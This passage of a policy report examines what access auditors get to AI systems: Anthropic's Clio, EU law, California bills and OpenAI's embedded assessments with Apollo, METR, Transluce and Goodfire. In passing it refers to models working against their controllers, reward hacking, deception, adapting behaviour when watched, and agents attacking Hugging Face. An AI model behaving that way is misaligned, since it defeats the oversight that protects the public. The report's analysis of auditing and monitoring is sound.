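A summary of what people do with a system is a middle option between raw logs and bare counts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name that Anthropic built to produce such summaries. One of Anthropic's models reads each conversation and records features such as its topic, leaving out personal details. Clio groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then drops groups with too few users, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Anthropic's staff can browse the result without reading the conversations.

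In an analysis of a million conversations with Claude, the most common use was developing web and mobile apps, at over 10 per cent. Clio also revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic also used it to find harmless conversations that its safety filters had wrongly flagged, such as those of people who wanted help with their own CVs. A harms auditor would be interested in the wrongly flagged conversations, and a frontier tester in coordinated misuse.

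Clio is still a poor substitute for what either of them asks for. It groups conversations by topic, so it doesn't show whether the filters wrongly flagged more CVs from one ethnic group than from another, and most conversations don't state the user's ethnicity anyway. The minimum group size removes one-off incidents. Its privacy protections rest on instructions, thresholds and testing, not on a mathematical guarantee like differential privacy's. Anthropic also runs Clio on its own data, so outsiders have to trust the company's summary. Auditors could test such a system by planting made-up conversations with known faults and checking whether the faults appear in the summaries.

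Brundage and colleagues suggest a related use of AI, in which a model summarises or analyses documents too sensitive for the auditor to see. The auditor would then need a reason to trust that model. The researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face could catch GPT-5.6 Sol's errors in analysing the raw transcripts because they had the transcripts themselves. Auditors who received only the summary could not have done so.

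### Conflicts that no technique removes

Better technology could largely solve the problem of protecting weights during a test, and much of the problem of analysing personal records without spreading them. An enclave can prove that a result is correct, but a contract or law determines whether a journalist may print it or a company may redact it. Technology also can't determine how a regulator divides its budget between the two kinds of audit. The trade-off between protecting one person and reporting on a very small group is mathematical, so a better algorithm can reduce the noise but can't eliminate it.

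Deletion is the hardest of these conflicts to settle, because every method described here needs records that still exist and that a computer can read. OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it was developing encryption that would make private ChatGPT conversations inaccessible to anyone else, "even OpenAI". Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases, such as cyberattacks or threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of human reviewers.

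That would protect users from hackers, governments and newspapers' lawyers. Frontier testers might still learn something from the serious cases, but only those that OpenAI's automated systems recognised. A harms auditor checking whether ChatGPT gives worse medical advice to one group of users than to another would have no conversations to examine unless users donated their own. People who volunteer their chats are not a random sample of users, and those who have been harmed may be more or less willing than others to share them.

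## What access have laws and company agreements granted?

Auditors got most of the evidence described so far through a company's goodwill, a court order or a freedom-of-information request. A few laws, most of them European, now require companies to provide some of it. In September 2026, two leading AI developers also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The usefulness of these laws and promises depends on who may ask for access, what the company must show them and on what grounds it can refuse.

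### Platform data under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, gives harms auditors their best legal claim to outcome data. It applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large.

Regulators can demand the data they need to check a platform's compliance and make it explain how its algorithms work. Researchers have a narrower right to obtain non-public data, either to study "systemic risks", which include discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights, or to check whether the platform's countermeasures work. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data safe, and publish their results free of charge. A newsroom such as Lighthouse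 Reports would probably not qualify on its own.

The Commission set out the procedure in a delegated act (detailed rules that supplement a law), which took effect on 29 October 2025. A researcher applies to the national regulator, usually in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters. The regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must also propose an alternative. The regulator makes the final decision and can require the researcher to work in a secure environment.

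This could fill one of the gaps in an employer's records, which leave out people who never saw the job advertisement. A researcher could ask the platform how often it showed the advertisement to women and to men. The wait of four months or more would matter little to a study of a year's advertising, but it would be too long for a frontier tester with a week before release.

Article 40 separately requires platforms to let researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, study data that anyone can see on the site. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the social media company X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, partly for breaking this rule. X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically, and the Commission found that X's procedure for granting access put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other breaches concerned X's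 paid check marks and its register of advertisements, so the fine doesn't show what the Commission would do to a platform that refused to hand over internal records.

#### Whether chatbots count

A chatbot falls under Article 40 only if it is, or is part of, a designated platform or search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold for designation. But the duties don't begin until four months after the Commission designates the service. If the designation covered only the search feature, a researcher could ask for records of answers based on web searches, but perhaps not for records of medical advice that the chatbot gave without searching.

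Chatbots built into a designated platform are in a different position. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the same Act into X's use of the chatbot Grok on its platform.

### Hiring tools and other high-risk systems

Employers and vendors of hiring tools are outside Article 40, but the EU's AI Act covers them. It classes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits as high-risk, and each member state appoints market surveillance authorities to check such systems. Article 74 of the Act entitles these authorities to "full access" to the documentation and to the developer's training, validation and testing data, by remote connection where appropriate.

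Source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons, need the code to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have already exhausted tests based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. Google argued for a similar order of priority in 2021. This order is reasonable for a harms auditor, since Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the health-risk score from records and documentation.

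The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Developers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can request them. An employer that deletes its logs as soon as the Act allows would have only half the records for a yearly audit like the one New York City requires. The Act doesn't require the logs to state each applicant's sex or ethnic group, or how the people hired performed, so an authority could have every document and log the Act requires and still be unable to calculate an impact ratio.

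Article 77 comes closest to what harms auditors ask for. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documentation that the Act requires. If the documentation isn't enough to determine whether a system has infringed someone's rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. Journalists, academics and campaign groups have no such right. They can complain to the authority, and a person affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer to explain the system's role. That explanation covers only the person's own decision, so they can't use it to compare their treatment with anyone else's.

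Much of this has yet to take effect. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for hiring and the other listed uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Until those dates, the Act doesn't oblige vendors to write the documentation or keep the logs that an authority might want to see.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

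The AI Act gives the Commission the power to access general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model when the developer's documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts, so a frontier tester could get access this way, but only on the Commission's behalf. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

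The Act does not specify how deep the access goes. It mentions APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". On 12 March 2026 the Commission published a draft implementing regulation with a much longer list: model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, inspection of the system's state, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) sets out this list for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

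The draft would also let the Commission order a developer to switch off logging that could track the evaluation. A developer that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them, much as a vendor might recognise an auditor's invented CVs.

Uuk welcomes these powers, partly because they reduce the risk of long legal battles over what "appropriate" means. That benefit depends on the adopted wording, since a developer facing a demand for weights would have more room to argue if the regulation didn't mention them. Uuk also identifies several gaps in the draft:

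- It sets no minimum length for an evaluation and leaves the time to the Commission's discretion.
- It doesn't make clear that the Commission can test a version without safety measures as well as the version on sale.
- It doesn't require the Commission to publish any findings, even in summary.

The lack of a duty to publish would trouble harms auditors most, because an evaluator with employee-level access could find a serious fault and the public might never hear of it.

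Under the draft, whether an expert counts as independent depends partly on any contracts with a developer during the previous 12 months. Uuk wants stricter rules that also count research funding, advisory roles and free computing, but proposes delaying the limits on past ties until August 2028 because so few people are qualified. Strict rules on past ties could exclude organisations that learned to audit frontier models by working with the companies that build them.

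The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It is therefore doubtful whether the Commission could demand access to a model that a developer uses only internally, like the one behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

#### The code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) has a safety chapter for developers of the most capable models. Developers who sign it promise to have independent outsiders evaluate a model before release, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or they have searched properly and found nobody qualified.

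Signatories also promise to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access after release, including to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. They agree not to take legal action against those evaluators for research that follows certain rules. These terms meet several of the frontier testers' requests, but the developer still chooses the evaluators and judges whether an exception applies, under the Commission's supervision.

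A developer can also choose not to sign and instead show its compliance with the AI Act another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

### State bills in the United States

California nearly gave auditors of frontier models a legal right to evidence. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required yearly independent audits and entitled the auditors to unredacted materials. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, though a developer could comply by reporting that there was no outside involvement.

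Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with who should do the auditing. SB 813 would have had state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Developers would have joined voluntarily in return for some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Each body would have proposed its own approach to audits, so an auditor's access would have depended on the plan of the body the developer chose. AB 1405 proposed a public register where AI auditors could enrol and people could report their misconduct. The register might help an employer find a competent auditor, but enrolling wouldn't entitle the auditor to anyone's records.

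A state can also get evidence by suing. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the case proceeds, the state can demand internal documents before trial. OpenAI could contest those demands, as it did with the newspapers, but a judge would rule on them.

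### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have offered testers of frontier models deeper access than most of these laws grant, on terms the companies largely control. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same.

Nine days later, the research organisation GovAI published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which defines such an arrangement as "employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff, and documentation". Its authors include Charnock and Casper, whose earlier papers argued for deeper access to models. They now argue that the risks also depend on how a developer uses and governs its models internally, which a test through an outside interface can't reveal. They recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports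 at least quarterly and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns. They say the assessments should cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and alignment, meaning whether the models act as their developers intend.

On 29 September, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so an auditor could not use it in court against a company that refused access.

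Anthropic has since given METR employee-like access, but its redactions of METR's report left the public with little to check.

#### What OpenAI granted

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two newcomers, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

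| Assessor | What it will examine | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against the people and systems that control them, and whether anyone would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and conversations with researchers |
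| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards | Checkpoints, records of training and test episodes, and monitoring records, all from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally, raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
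| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them and improve alignment | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform |

This is much more access than outside testers had before. In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API and received written answers from OpenAI. METR can now examine how misbehaviour developed over a training run, a question OpenAI had excluded from the Hugging Face investigation. Access to training data can help Apollo investigate whether training rewarded the behaviour it is looking for. Transluce can check whether OpenAI's tests would catch deception, manipulation or reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

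The arrangements also differ in length. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Transluce's arrangement lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

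METR had asked for more than OpenAI agreed to. In its alignment assessment proposal of October 2026, METR described a broad survey of misalignment, meant to establish the worst that a developer's agents could plausibly do. Mother Jones reports that METR also wanted access to the company's training code and simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive", though METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring systems, but they have not yet settled its scope.

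Goodfire is the only one of the four whose assignment centres on model internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's analysis may well make the models safer, but it is a weaker check on OpenAI than an assessment written for outsiders.

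#### What OpenAI can refuse

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce can ask for more access at any time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI pays for computing and supplies the equipment and workspace, but Transluce accepts no fee. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

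OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose OpenAI's tests reliably detect deception in every released model but miss it in an internal one. The public report could include only the reassuring results, while the board committee would receive the full version.

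Apollo negotiated different limits with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. It may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

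Apollo also can't publish something it learned in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a weekend, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or another source, such as the monitor's records. If OpenAI declined to confirm the claim, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

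Both organisations secured the right to explain publicly how the restrictions affected their work, and Transluce will also report which requests OpenAI granted and which it refused. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, by contrast, a company could withdraw before publication without readers learning why. Under the new terms, readers should at least know that something is missing, even if they can't know what.

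#### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Critics say OpenAI has retreated from Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees at all. Apollo may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

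An employee with a safety concern might not want the company involved. Von Arx argues that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, but an approved list of interviewees makes that harder because the person who knows about a problem may not be on it.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar objections. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that embedded auditing can't achieve its purpose unless auditors have the access of an employee, and that being "hired to do a specific job" is not the same. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled auditors negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company, although Altman had already promised far more. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's ostensible reason for the dismissals was that the three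 had shared information inappropriately in a collaboration with outsiders. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they could discourage other employees from talking to assessors.

OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking its safety claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution, and links the programme to the company's commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz notes that it doesn't mention Altman's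 pledge.

The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept the pledge. Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The programme also falls short of what GovAI recommends, because the assessments are temporary and none of the four assignments covers the security controls and permissions that limit internal agents. Mowshowitz adds that none of the assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

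It is less clear how much access the assessors should have had. "Employee-like" is a vague standard, because a company doesn't let every employee see everything. OpenAI's staff might also write less candidly on Slack if outsiders could read it. METR's version, the access of an employee who studies similar questions, is easier to apply. An assessor looking into training, for example, would get the training code but not the payroll. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots as a first step but insists that they don't fulfil the promise.

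### Which demands the instruments meet

None of these laws or agreements requires an employer to give an independent auditor its hiring decisions with group labels attached. The Digital Services Act comes closest, but it covers only online platforms. The AI Act's requirements for hiring tools produce documents and logs for public authorities. Testers of frontier models have gained more access, especially since September 2026, but either the Commission or the developer must grant the deepest access. None of the four assessors at OpenAI is assigned to check whether its products treat some groups of users worse than others.

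| Instrument | Outcome data or logs | Documents and training data | Access to the model | Who can use it | Whose demand it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Platform data, including non-public data | Explanations of algorithms, for regulators | None specified | Regulators and vetted researchers; others for public data | Harms auditors', for platforms only |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs kept for at least six months | Documentation and data sets | Technical tests; source code as a last resort | Public authorities | Harms auditors', in part and indirectly |
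| AI Act, Article 92, with the draft regulation of March 2026 | Possibly, through employee-level access | Source code and employee-level access | API, weights and infrastructure | The Commission and its experts | Frontier testers', if the Commission appoints them |
| EU code of practice | None for outsiders | As needed for the evaluation | Versions with few safety measures, chain of thought | Evaluators whom the developer accepts | Frontier testers', in part |
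| California's SB 53 | None for outsiders | Published safety frameworks and reports | None | Anyone can read them | Both, to a small extent |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Flagged behaviour from internal use | Training data and test results | Selected models and checkpoints | Six Apollo staff | Frontier testers', in large part |
| OpenAI and METR | Training, test and monitoring records from one run | Those records only | Checkpoints from that run | METR | Frontier testers', for one run |
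| OpenAI and Transluce | Transcripts of training and tests | Selected tests and safety documents | A handful of models, raw chain of thought | Staff whom OpenAI approves | Frontier testers', in part |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | None specified | None specified | Model internals during training | Goodfire's researchers | Frontier testers', but mainly for OpenAI's own use |
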